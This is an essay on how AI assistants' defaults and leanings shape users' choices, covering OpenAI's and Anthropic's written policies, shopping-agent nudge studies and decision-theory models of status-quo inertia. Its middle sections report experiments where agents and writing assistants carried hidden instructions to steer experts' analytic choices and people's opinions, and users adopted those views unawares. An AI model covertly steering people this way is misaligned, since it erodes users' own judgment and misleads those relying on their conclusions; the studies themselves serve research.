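OpenAI's main practical reason for writing defaults down is predictability. It thinks it impractical for a model to work out from general principles each time whether a programmer wants an explanation or just the code, and people would find the results harder to predict. Written defaults also give the public something specific to criticize. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide where to draw the lines, and people would have no way to debate them.

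OpenAI doesn't think a more intelligent model could find the right defaults by itself, at least where ethics is involved, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which tradeoffs to make. It describes what counts as helpful and safe as the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making". The company therefore agrees that first-order values shape the defaults, and it defends this on the grounds that people can read those values, argue about them and mostly override them.

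OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, as described in *Collective alignment* (2025). Their views largely agreed with the *Model Spec*, and OpenAI changed some of the text where they didn't. This resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that the people affected by an AI system should agree on the standards for its role, although answering a company's survey gives people much less power than negotiating those standards would.

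Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list. Anthropic also wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI says its document is primarily for humans. The constitution uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human writing went into its training.

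This approach may work better than a list in situations that nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't easily predict how Claude will apply a word like "wisdom" to a particular pension form. Each company's document describes how it wants its models to behave, and both companies admit that the models don't always behave that way. A published default is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when a user hasn't stated a preference.

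### The objection to "no agenda"

One aim in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, is to avoid steering users with an agenda. The rule is clear and useful when it comes to OpenAI's revenue, which the assistant must not pursue. When a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the assistant should therefore compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough, rather than urge her to upgrade. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to act as an enforcer of morality.

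Critics concerned about animals and the environment reply that an assistant can't avoid having an agenda. It has to suggest a dinner with or without meat when a user mentions no diet, and a two-week vacation with or without flying. If it usually suggests chicken and a flight, the critics argue, it favors convenience and present habits over animals and the climate, and omitting those interests from the written policy is as much a stance as including them. They would prefer that the assistant suggest plant-based and low-emission options by default, explain this openly, and make it easy to opt out.

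Most people eat meat, so a chicken recipe probably suits the average user who didn't specify. But this reasoning counts only the user's preferences. OpenAI assumes users care about four things, including kindness and the flourishing of humanity. The list doesn't include animals or the environment, though kindness could extend to animals. A public survey can't completely fill this gap, because animals and people not yet born can't answer it. OpenAI also doesn't consistently limit its concern to users, since it tells the assistant to choose actions that minimize disruption to non-users as well.

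A better reply is that the critics' argument supports too many defaults. If every dinner suggestion takes a stance, then suggesting lentils does so as much as suggesting chicken. Someone who wants the assistant to promote local farmers, or to follow a religion's dietary rules, could start from the same premise. To justify lentils as the default, the critics need a further claim, for instance that the suffering of farmed animals is bad enough to outweigh a small inconvenience to the cook. Many people would accept that claim, but it is a first-order value judgment and has to be argued for directly.

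OpenAI has a reason to hesitate even if the claim is true. It worries that training models to decide which instructions to obey, based on its own view of what is good for society, would mean making moral judgments on a very broad scale. That worry applies less to default suggestions, since a cook who asks for chicken would still get chicken. But a company that changed what its assistant suggests for dinner would still be trying to influence the diets of an enormous number of people who hadn't asked for that. The influence might be smaller than the critics hope, because Jachimowicz and colleagues' review found that defaults had a weaker effect on environmental choices.

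## How an AI's suggestion becomes the person's judgment

A cook who gets a chicken recipe knows that the assistant suggested it, and she can ask for lentils instead. The assistant's influence is harder to notice when the assistant also gives reasons. If an agent recommends 6% to the employee and explains why, she may repeat the explanation to her sister a week later and think of it as her own view.

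Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial that tested the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

### An agent with a hidden lean

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for farmers. All the analysts had experience with causal inference, a set of methods for estimating a program's effect when people weren't randomly assigned to it.

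According to a Chinese news report on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), the board would keep the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but didn't say how to measure productivity. The analysts had to settle that and three other questions, and each answer could move the estimate by several percentage points.

For each analyst and each question, a virtual coin flip, which the analysts did not know about, determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, bring it up, and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavorable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence was clearly against the option.

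| Question | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Count each farm equally | Count bigger producers more | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time | Compare levels, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those that enrolled | The full membership | 81% |

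Overall, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin would match their choices 50% of the time if the agent had no influence, so some of the 86% is luck. To remove the luck, let a be the share who choose an option when the agent favors it, and b the share who choose it when the agent opposes it. If half of the agents lean each way, the share who follow the agent is

F = (a + (1 − b)) / 2, so a − b = 2F − 1.

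With F at 0.86, the difference is 0.72. Assuming nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the coin by chance.

Fifty people is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a 72-point difference with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but a trial this size could easily miss a moderate difference between groups.

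### Unformed judgment and error

Most research on overreliance on AI uses questions that have a right answer, such as a medical diagnosis, so researchers can count how often people accept an AI's mistake. In one such experiment, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues and described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people received advice on choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. The researchers designed each choice to have one best option and three worse ones. Advisors with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted people's preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. People who followed them got a product that suited them less well.

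Herdağdelen and colleagues chose questions on which the evidence supports more than one answer, so the choice depends on the person's assumptions. An analyst who measured yield per hectare because the agent recommended it was not mistaken, since yield per dollar was no more correct. The trial therefore tested what happens when the evidence leaves a question open and the expert may not have made up her mind.

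Many of the analysts probably hadn't formed a firm view before the agent gave its own. According to the German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and would probably have had firmer views about data from their own field.

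In 38 cases, an analyst expressed a preference before the agent spoke. When the agent disagreed, 60% of these analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. This 53-point difference shows that the agent's lean still had a large effect on people who had spoken first, though perhaps a smaller one than the 72 points overall. The comparison with the overall figure is rough because there were few cases and the analysts decided for themselves when to speak. One analyst who switched had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent argued against two of his choices, and he told it to go with its recommendation.

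Some of the questions involved values as well as statistics. Weighting every farm equally counts a smallholder as much as the largest producer, while weighting by production favors whatever helps the big farms. The board hadn't said whose gains mattered more, and many of the analysts hadn't considered it. In 90% of cases the weighting matched the result of a coin flip, although the finished report would look as though someone had thought about the choice.

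### From small choices to the recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favored expanding the service or discontinuing it. When it favored expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expanding, compared with 36% when it favored discontinuing. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, but this could be chance too (p = 0.110). With only about 25 people on each side, the trial is too small to distinguish a moderate effect from none.

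The agent may have had less influence at this stage because little was left to decide. An analyst could compare her estimate with the board's threshold, but the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, which mostly followed the coin. From those four coin flips alone, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They hadn't committed to this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect. They registered their main analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which is a flaw, though it seems unlikely to account for an effect that large.

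An employer who tells an agent to leave final decisions to people might therefore protect their judgment less than she expects. An employee could choose her own contribution rate, but if the agent has already set the retirement age, the expected return and the income she will need, one rate may look obviously right.

### Whose reasons?

Afterward, the analysts explained why they had picked each option over its alternative, without access to the conversation. 77% of the analysts repeated arguments the agent had made, some of them nearly word for word. 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed every lean were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, with average ratings of 71 and 73 out of 100.

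The evidence that the analysts didn't know where their views came from is weaker. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and they were asked for their reasons, not where those reasons came from. Someone convinced by a colleague will usually give the colleague's argument without mentioning the conversation. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, someone who read only the explanations would rarely learn that an agent had been involved, and would have no reason to suspect that the opposite recommendation had been just as likely to appear.

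### Is honest argument a problem?

Perhaps nothing went wrong. The agent gave honest reasons, the analysts found them convincing, and we generally want experts to respond to good reasons. Hausman and Welch objected to nudges because they influence people without rational persuasion, but this agent tried to persuade the analysts rationally.

Many of the analysts would have found the opposite case equally convincing. A good argument for yield per hectare shows that it is a reasonable measure, but showing that it is better than yield per dollar requires examining the case for yield per dollar too. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. So each step of its argument could be sound and still leave the analyst without a complete reason for preferring one option.

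Making the agent more informative wouldn't necessarily help. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 conversations and found AI systems reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. More facts usually help a listener, but they can leave her worse informed about a choice if nearly all of them favor one side.

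The analysts might also have been right to trust the agent. Outside the experiment, an agent's recommendation isn't chosen by a coin flip, and it may reflect something the analyst doesn't know. Following it would then be sensible, just as it is sensible to follow a default that a knowledgeable person recommends. This defense is strong when one option is better, but much weaker when both are defensible and the choice depends on what matters, because knowing more statistics doesn't equip an agent to judge how much a smallholder's interests should count.

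Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. The data scientist Stephen Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, wants to be able to say how a conclusion would change under the alternatives before he puts his name on it. His test seems more useful for the cooperative. If the service clears the threshold under every reasonable combination of choices, it hardly matters who made them. The board should know if the service clears it under only half of those combinations.

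### Fewer serious flaws

Giving up the agent would have drawbacks too. Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI, and 新智元 reports that six of them made errors in method or code serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The AI users were also faster, with a median time of 65 minutes rather than 90.

The comparison isn't part of the randomized trial, because the 11 had chosen to work without AI and may have differed from the others in skill or care. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports less favorable results from observing 20 professionals as they used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less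 of it.

Both results could be true. A good agent may prevent coding errors in a well-defined analysis and still make mistakes that a user who delegates everything will miss. But even if an agent made no errors, that wouldn't settle the four questions in the cooperative's data, because a reviewer looking for mistakes won't find one in either answer.

### Writing assistants with opinions

An AI can also change what people think without recommending anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. Two other groups had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden prompt made the suggestions favorable to social media for one group and critical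 for the other. Writers could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

The assistant's suggestions affected both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterward. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" and compare it to the effect of a default, because the assistant makes one opinion easier to express than another. They chose a topic on which people were unlikely to have entrenched views, and they deliberately made the assistant strongly biased. In early tests, the model had started to agree with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden prompt to keep it arguing for its assigned side. An ordinary assistant might therefore have less influence on someone who already has a firm view.

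*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) tested the idea on more contentious subjects in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The subjects included the death penalty, voting by felons and standardized tests, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most of them didn't realize it. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and says it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. So the effect can't come only from people persuading themselves of what they had agreed to write.

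A half-point shift could move an undecided person off the midpoint, though it won't turn a firm opponent of the death penalty into a supporter. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that his team had warned people about the bias before or after the task and that "nothing helped". These surveys measure attitudes soon after writing, so they don't show how long the change lasts, which matters for judging AI systems that alter what people want over the longer run.

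### One lean, millions of users

In the Anthropic trial, a coin flip assigned about half of the agents to each lean, so their effects on the group roughly canceled out. Ordinary agents aren't randomly assigned a lean. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it one, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports.

Suppose 1,000 teams face one of these questions and would split evenly on their own. If each team's agent leans toward a randomly chosen option, and the lean shifts choices as much as it did in the trial, the split stays near 500 to 500. If all the agents lean the same way, it becomes 860 to 140. Two unaided teams would make the same choices on all four questions about 6% of the time (1 in 16), assuming the choices are independent. When their agents share a lean on each question, they agree on any one question with probability 0.86² + 0.14²,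 or about 0.76, and on all four about 33% of the time.

A reader who sees many teams reach the same answer will naturally take it as confirmation, because separate analysts usually make different mistakes. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and worry that it could also make AI safety reviews less independent. Adding more teams wouldn't reveal the problem, just as hiring more annotators doesn't cancel out a habit they all share. A shared push on opinions doesn't average out either. A half-point shift is small for one writer but large for a country's average.

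The effect is probably smaller than these figures, since the experiments used assistants with strong, deliberate leans and real users can choose among several companies' models. Clearer instructions can also weaken a shared lean. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the model GLM-5.2 reached different conclusions about whether an exposure causes disease, depending on whether the framing fitted prior beliefs. The gap was 88 percentage points when the prompt left the method open, 72 when it stated what the agent should estimate, and 54 when it also identified which measurements came after the exposure. But users can give such instructions only if they already know what they want the agent to estimate.

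Agreement is also useful because boards can compare results if every cooperative weights its farms the same way. Scientific fields adopt conventions partly for this reason. But if a thousand teams each believe they chose equal weights independently, they may not realize they are following a convention that they could debate and change.

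## How AI agents respond to defaults set by websites and sellers

An agent acting for someone who left the details open already has defaults from its training and its developer's written policy. On a website, it also encounters preselected options, rankings and badges that other people designed, often to sell something. The pension form that the employee's agent opens, for example, already has 3% filled in. If millions of people use agents built on the same model, a seller who finds out what sways that model can influence all their purchases at once.

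Consumer agents have spread quickly. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026, and NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set one up within a month and a half. Meta says shopping is the most common use. So far, agents seem to browse much more than they buy. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded only $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier. According to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Meta says Muse checks with users before it buys anything, though by then it may already have picked the product.

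### Groceries for a dinner with friends

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had 3,600 agents shop in a simulated online supermarket. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes, milk and pasta, for a total of 21,600 choices. The prompt mentioned a meal for friends and told the agent to select its "preferred product" in each category, but didn't state any preferences of the user's. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high.

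Halimeh and colleagues showed a third of the agents a neutral page. Another third saw a page where the store had preselected one of the two products in each category, and the rest saw a label saying that one of the two had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers pushed half of the agents toward one set of products and half toward the other, so agents that ignored the nudge would pick the target product 50% of the time, even if they strongly preferred one brand.

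| Page | Picked the target, no reasoning | Picked the target, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

By the same calculation as in the farming cooperative trial, the opposite default would have reversed about 84% of choices made without reasoning and 72% of those made with it. The opposite label would have reversed more than 90% in both cases. The default multiplied the odds of picking the target by about 9, and the label by about 37. Agents followed both nudges more than people did in the experiment on which the store was modeled.

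Reasoning weakened the default and strengthened the social cue. It roughly halved the odds that an agent kept the preselected product, and multiplied the odds that it chose the labeled one by 1.7. The effects differed greatly between models. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from keeping the default 84% of the time to 48%, at which point the default had no effect, while GPT-5.4-mini went from following the label 91% of the time to 99%. Larger models accounted for most of the drop in keeping the default, and smaller ones for most of the rise in following the label, but Halimeh and colleagues hadn't predicted that pattern and treat it as tentative.

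Following the label may not be a fault. High customer satisfaction is a reason to buy one carton of milk over another, especially for an agent that knows nothing about its user's taste, and a model that thinks longer may be making more use of the only relevant fact on the page. The researchers had assigned the label at random, so it carried no information, but the agents couldn't have known that. Sticking with the default is harder to defend, because selecting the other milk takes an agent almost no effort. In Goldin and Reck's terms, the agents behaved as though g were large.

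### A game with a right answer

Nobody can tell from the groceries whether the nudges did any harm, since the user had given no basis for calling either pasta better. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had earlier tested eight older models on a game in which some choices really are better. The player picks one of several baskets, each containing hidden quantities of different prizes. The player knows what each prize is worth. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11, a basket with eight As and three Bs pays

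19 × 8 + 11 × 3 = 185 points.

Players lost two points for each quantity they uncovered, so playing well depended partly on knowing when to stop looking. In some games, the player could first accept or decline a default, which was always the basket with the most prizes in total.

In an earlier study, people ended up with that basket 51% of the time when there was no default and 88% of the time when it was the default. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did. With the default, average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points for people and from 143 to 180 for GPT-4o Mini, which had spent far too much on uncovering quantities when it had no default.

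Other games opened with a suggestion to consider a particular basket, which the experimenters had picked at random. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. This time the models lost points by following it. People earned about 171 points without the suggestion and 172 with it. GPT-4o matched people without the suggestion, but no model earned more than 159 with it. Models also sometimes gave up a basket they had already chosen for a worse one suggested later, although two of the eight accepted these late suggestions less often than people did.

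The models were compliant in both kinds of game, but only the default came from a sensible rule.

### Where a product sits on the page

Any ranking of products creates a default, because something has to come first. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store called ACES that showed eight products in two rows of four. They told the agent that the shopper hadn't specified any requirements and asked it to judge what would suit a typical person. They randomized the products' positions, badges, prices and ratings, then estimated how much each affected the agent's choice.

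If all eight products were identical and position didn't matter, each slot would win 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply something quite different:

| Model | Top left | Best slot | Worst slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 37% (top left) | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% |

All three models favored the top row, but their column preferences differed, so no single slot is best for every agent. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so they weren't caused by how the models read images. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. This change could have altered which stapler a user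 received, even if the user had never mentioned position.

Badges also affected which products the agents chose. A product that would otherwise be chosen 10% of the time was chosen between 20% and 43% of the time with an "Overall Pick" badge, depending on the model, and between 8% and 9% of the time with a "Sponsored" tag. Discounting advertising seems sensible, but the "Overall Pick" badge may also reflect commercial interests, since the store's owner decides which product gets it.

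### Measuring a cue in dollars

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) audited how AI agents chose between two closely matched products. GPT-4o, the main model tested, took the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The researchers showed each product first equally often, so position alone shifted a net 13% or so of the choices. GPT-4o took the first option about 65% of the time when the sentences attached to the products gave it little other basis for choosing.

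Percentages like these don't show how much a cue matters. If two products are otherwise the same, even a trivial cue can win every time, and a strong cue can't do better than that. Buecheler and colleagues therefore raised the price of the product with the cue until the agent chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent picks that product at a price g percent higher than its rival's, then

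price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2.

In one test, GPT-4o chose between two pairs of headphones with the same features and ratings, but one description ended by calling the product a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. When both pairs were priced at $130, GPT-4o recommended the one described as a best-seller in all 144 trials. It still favored that pair as the price rose, and recommended the two equally often when that pair was about 13% more expensive. The added sentence was therefore worth roughly $17 to the seller, and the buyer would not see that amount listed as a charge.

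| What the sentence said | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 100% | 19.8% |
| The housing has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 in 10 return it) | 72% | 22.3% |

The serial number is useless to a buyer, yet it decided almost every trial when prices were equal. A small price difference removed almost all of its effect. The last row shows a difference in framing, like the survival and mortality statistics for lung cancer. Both products have the same return rate, but GPT-4o would pay about $29 more for the pair whose seller described that rate by how many buyers were satisfied. It showed no preference between "25%" and "1 in 4".

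A price-equivalent is roughly the cue's effect divided by the model's sensitivity to price, so a high figure can reflect a strong cue or low price sensitivity. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price, but it also hardly reacted to price when the products were identical and had no cues, so its choices don't necessarily show extreme gullibility. The figures are also fairly rough. For the best-seller sentence, they ranged from 10% to more than 26% across six pairs of headphones, and rewording the agent's task changed them by several points.

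### Ties and mistakes

An agent that picks the first of two identical headphones at the same price does its user no harm, since she would be equally happy with either. It does harm her if it still picks the first when the first costs more. Buecheler and colleagues used their method to measure the effect of position alone, with identical products and no added sentences. Being listed first offset a price difference of between 1% and 3.2% for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a large Llama model, or about $4 at most on a $130 pair. It offset 14%, or $18, for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro.

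The user in these trials didn't mention price, but she probably preferred the cheaper pair, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. If both pairs cost the same, they both belong to M, the earlier notation for the set of options that nothing else beats. When one costs $18 more, it drops out of M, and an agent that buys it has made an ordinary mistake. The agents in ACES also made mistakes of this kind. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time and Claude 4 about 29%. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the cheapest product about 9% of the time when the difference in price was small.

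Position can matter much more when the products aren't identical. Allouah and colleagues estimate that, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. The two studies used different models and layouts, but part of the gap probably comes from the products. When headphones are identical, a price difference settles the choice. A more expensive lamp may also be nicer, so the agent has to weigh price against looks and reviews, and position can affect its choice more. The user would be happy with some of those choices but not others, and she would have to compare all eight lamps herself to find out which.

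The best-seller sentence gives some evidence of quality, so a user might accept paying a few dollars more for a popular product, though perhaps not $17 more. It's harder to imagine a user knowingly paying $29 more because the same return rate was described more cheerfully. Choosing the first of two identical products doesn't harm the buyer, but the seller listed second could lose nearly every sale. Whoever runs the site controls the order and can charge sellers for a higher position.

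Users can reduce some of this influence by saying what they want. When instructed in ACES to ignore position and prioritize price, the agent gave prices more weight and the "Overall Pick" badge less, although some of the position effect remained. Halimeh and colleagues propose that websites tag preselected options and social cues in a form that agents can read, so that an agent can discount them, but shops that profit from their defaults have little reason to add these tags voluntarily.

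Agents may also make defaults harder to evaluate. Thaler and Sunstein's rule of minimizing opt-outs assumes that people who dislike a default will opt out of it. If agents fill in the forms and keep preselected options as often as they did in the supermarket, few people will opt out of any default. An employer who counted opt-outs might then conclude that the 3% default suited her staff very well, when she had measured only their agents' tendency to accept defaults.

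## Why the starting point decides when preferences are incomplete

An agent that keeps the 3% already in the box may be cautious rather than careless, following a rule to change nothing unless the employee clearly prefers the change. If she has no view, her rate under this rule depends on the form, since the agent would have kept 8% if the form had come with 8%. This is so even though the rule seems to keep the agent out of the matter by having it enter another rate only when she prefers one.

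### Several utility functions for one person

A single utility function can't leave two options unranked, but a set of several functions can. If u₁, u₂ and so on each measure one thing she cares about, then option x beats option y only when

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every i, with a strict > for at least one i.

When the functions rank the options differently, neither option beats the other. This explains why a $50 bonus for picking the high rate left the employee as undecided as before. The bonus raised one score slightly, but not enough to close the gap.

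Suppose she scores three options out of 10:

| Option | Present comfort | Later security |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3% of pay | 8 | 4 |
| B: 8% of pay | 5 | 9 |
| C: 8% of pay, in a cheaper fund | 6 | 10 |

Some of the fund's fees come out of her paycheck, so the cheaper fund improves both scores, and C beats B. She can't rank A against B or C. That leaves A and C in M, the set of options that no other option beats. The agent needs a second rule to choose between them.

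### Bewley's inertia rule

The economist Truman Bewley proposed such a rule in *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986). He dropped the assumption that people can rank every pair of options and added an assumption he called inertia, which says that a person accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. He had in mind people who can't assign probabilities to future events, so his several functions came from different forecasts. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011), she leaves the status quo only if the change raises her expected payoff under every probability distribution she takes seriously. If stocks do better than bonds under the optimistic forecasts and worse under the pessimistic ones, she keeps whichever she already holds.

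An agent that applies this rule to the pension and starts at A will stay there, because B and C both offer less comfort. If it starts at B, it moves to C. The employee's preferences and the agent's rule are the same in both cases, but she ends up saving 3% in one and 8% in the other because of the starting point, which a payroll vendor may have picked.

Even when the rule and the starting point are fixed, the outcome can depend on the order in which the agent considers the options. Suppose she starts in a badly run plan that scores 4 for comfort and 3 for security. All three options beat it. If the agent considers A first, it moves there and stays, but if it considers B first, it moves to B and then to C. The order in which a website lists the plans could therefore decide how much she saves. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) notes that earlier work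 based on incomplete preferences couldn't determine which option to take when several beat the status quo.

### A model with and without a status quo

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, offer a model that does. Without a status quo, the person picks the option with the highest total, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ. With one, she first discards every option that scores below the status quo on any function, then picks the highest total from what remains. The totals here are 12 for A, 14 for B and 16 for C. She would choose C if she started from B, from the badly run plan or from a blank form. She would end up with A, which has the lowest total of the three, only if she started there.

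Masatlioglu and Ok derive the model from assumptions about how people choose. One is that someone who would move to an option from a different starting point would keep it if she already had it. Another is that a hopeless starting point has no effect on the choice among alternatives. For example, a person whose default is homelessness should choose between job offers in Boston and San Diego as if she had no default at all. They admit that this example makes the assumption look better than it is. If she currently works in New York and is sure to leave, her present job might still tilt her toward another East Coast city.

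The total does the work that her preferences couldn't. C beats A by 16 to 12 only because the two scores count equally. If comfort counts w times as much as security, A comes out ahead when

8w + 4 > 6w + 10, or w > 3.

In the model, the weights come from what the person chooses when she has no status quo. She therefore has a complete ranking, but the status quo sometimes stops her from acting on it. An employee who can't choose between A and C even on a blank form has no such weights, so an agent that adds up her scores anyway is using weights of its own.

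Masatlioglu and Ok also describe a looser version, in which people tolerate a limited loss of each good. If the employee will accept losing two points on either score, an agent that starts at A can move to C, and she ends up with C whichever of the three options the agent starts from. If she will accept losing only one point, an agent that starts at A stays there. A designer can therefore remove the effect of the starting point in this example, but only by deciding how much comfort the employee can give up.

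### What the rule protects

Without inertia, an agent could do real damage through a series of harmless-looking steps. Suppose it starts at C. Her preferences don't rank A below C, so it moves her to A. They don't rank B below A, so it then moves her to B. She has now exchanged C for an option that is worse on both scores. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) explains that Bewley introduced inertia to prevent inconsistent series of choices like this one. Under his rule, no step lowers any score, so she can't end up worse off by her own lights than when the agent started, however often it acts. (Whether "do nothing" is the right yardstick for harm is a separate question.)

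Inertia also makes an agent easier to predict. An agent that chose freely between A and C might move her to 8% this year and back to 3% after a software update.

It can also respect choices she has already made. If she worked out a budget years ago and settled on 3%, her reasons could still be good even if she may have forgotten them. A rate that someone else chose can be informative too, as McKenzie and colleagues argued about defaults. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, suggest that if forms usually have the most common choice as the default, an employee who knows little about pensions might do well to copy it. They warn that copying can also lead a whole group to a poor choice, since people who copy make an option look popular without having examined it. Neither argument gives her much reason to keep a 3% rate that came with the payroll software.

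The drawback of this protection is that an agent at A would refuse an option that scored 7.9 for comfort and 10 for security. The rule also becomes stricter the more concerns a person has. If each concern is equally likely to favor the new option or the old one, independently of the others, the new option wins on all k of them with probability 1/2ᵏ. That is 1 in 4 for two concerns and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Real concerns overlap, so the odds are usually better, but an agent that takes many concerns into account will still seldom change anything.

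### Keeping things that have value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a stronger preference for what already exists, a bias toward keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not only for how much value it has. Suppose someone tells a household robot to improve the garden, and it replaces a healthy old apple tree with one that bears more fruit. Cohen's view suggests that something has gone wrong, even if the owner never mentioned the tree. The bias isn't absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out, so a large enough improvement could still justify the replacement.

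Cohen's argument goes further than Bewley's rule, under which a person would exchange B for C. It also applies to fewer cases, because few people cherish a contribution rate. It may protect trees and old neighborhoods while giving almost no support to keeping a 3% rate.

Others explain the same cases without a special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who wants to produce the most value can explain many of them by counting a thing's history as part of its value. The apple tree then gets a higher score, and the options can be compared as usual. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to the things in their lives, including things of fairly neutral value, and that breaking an attachment hurts. An agent can check for such attachments. The employee may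 not care about 3% at all but be very attached to the apartment it lets her afford.

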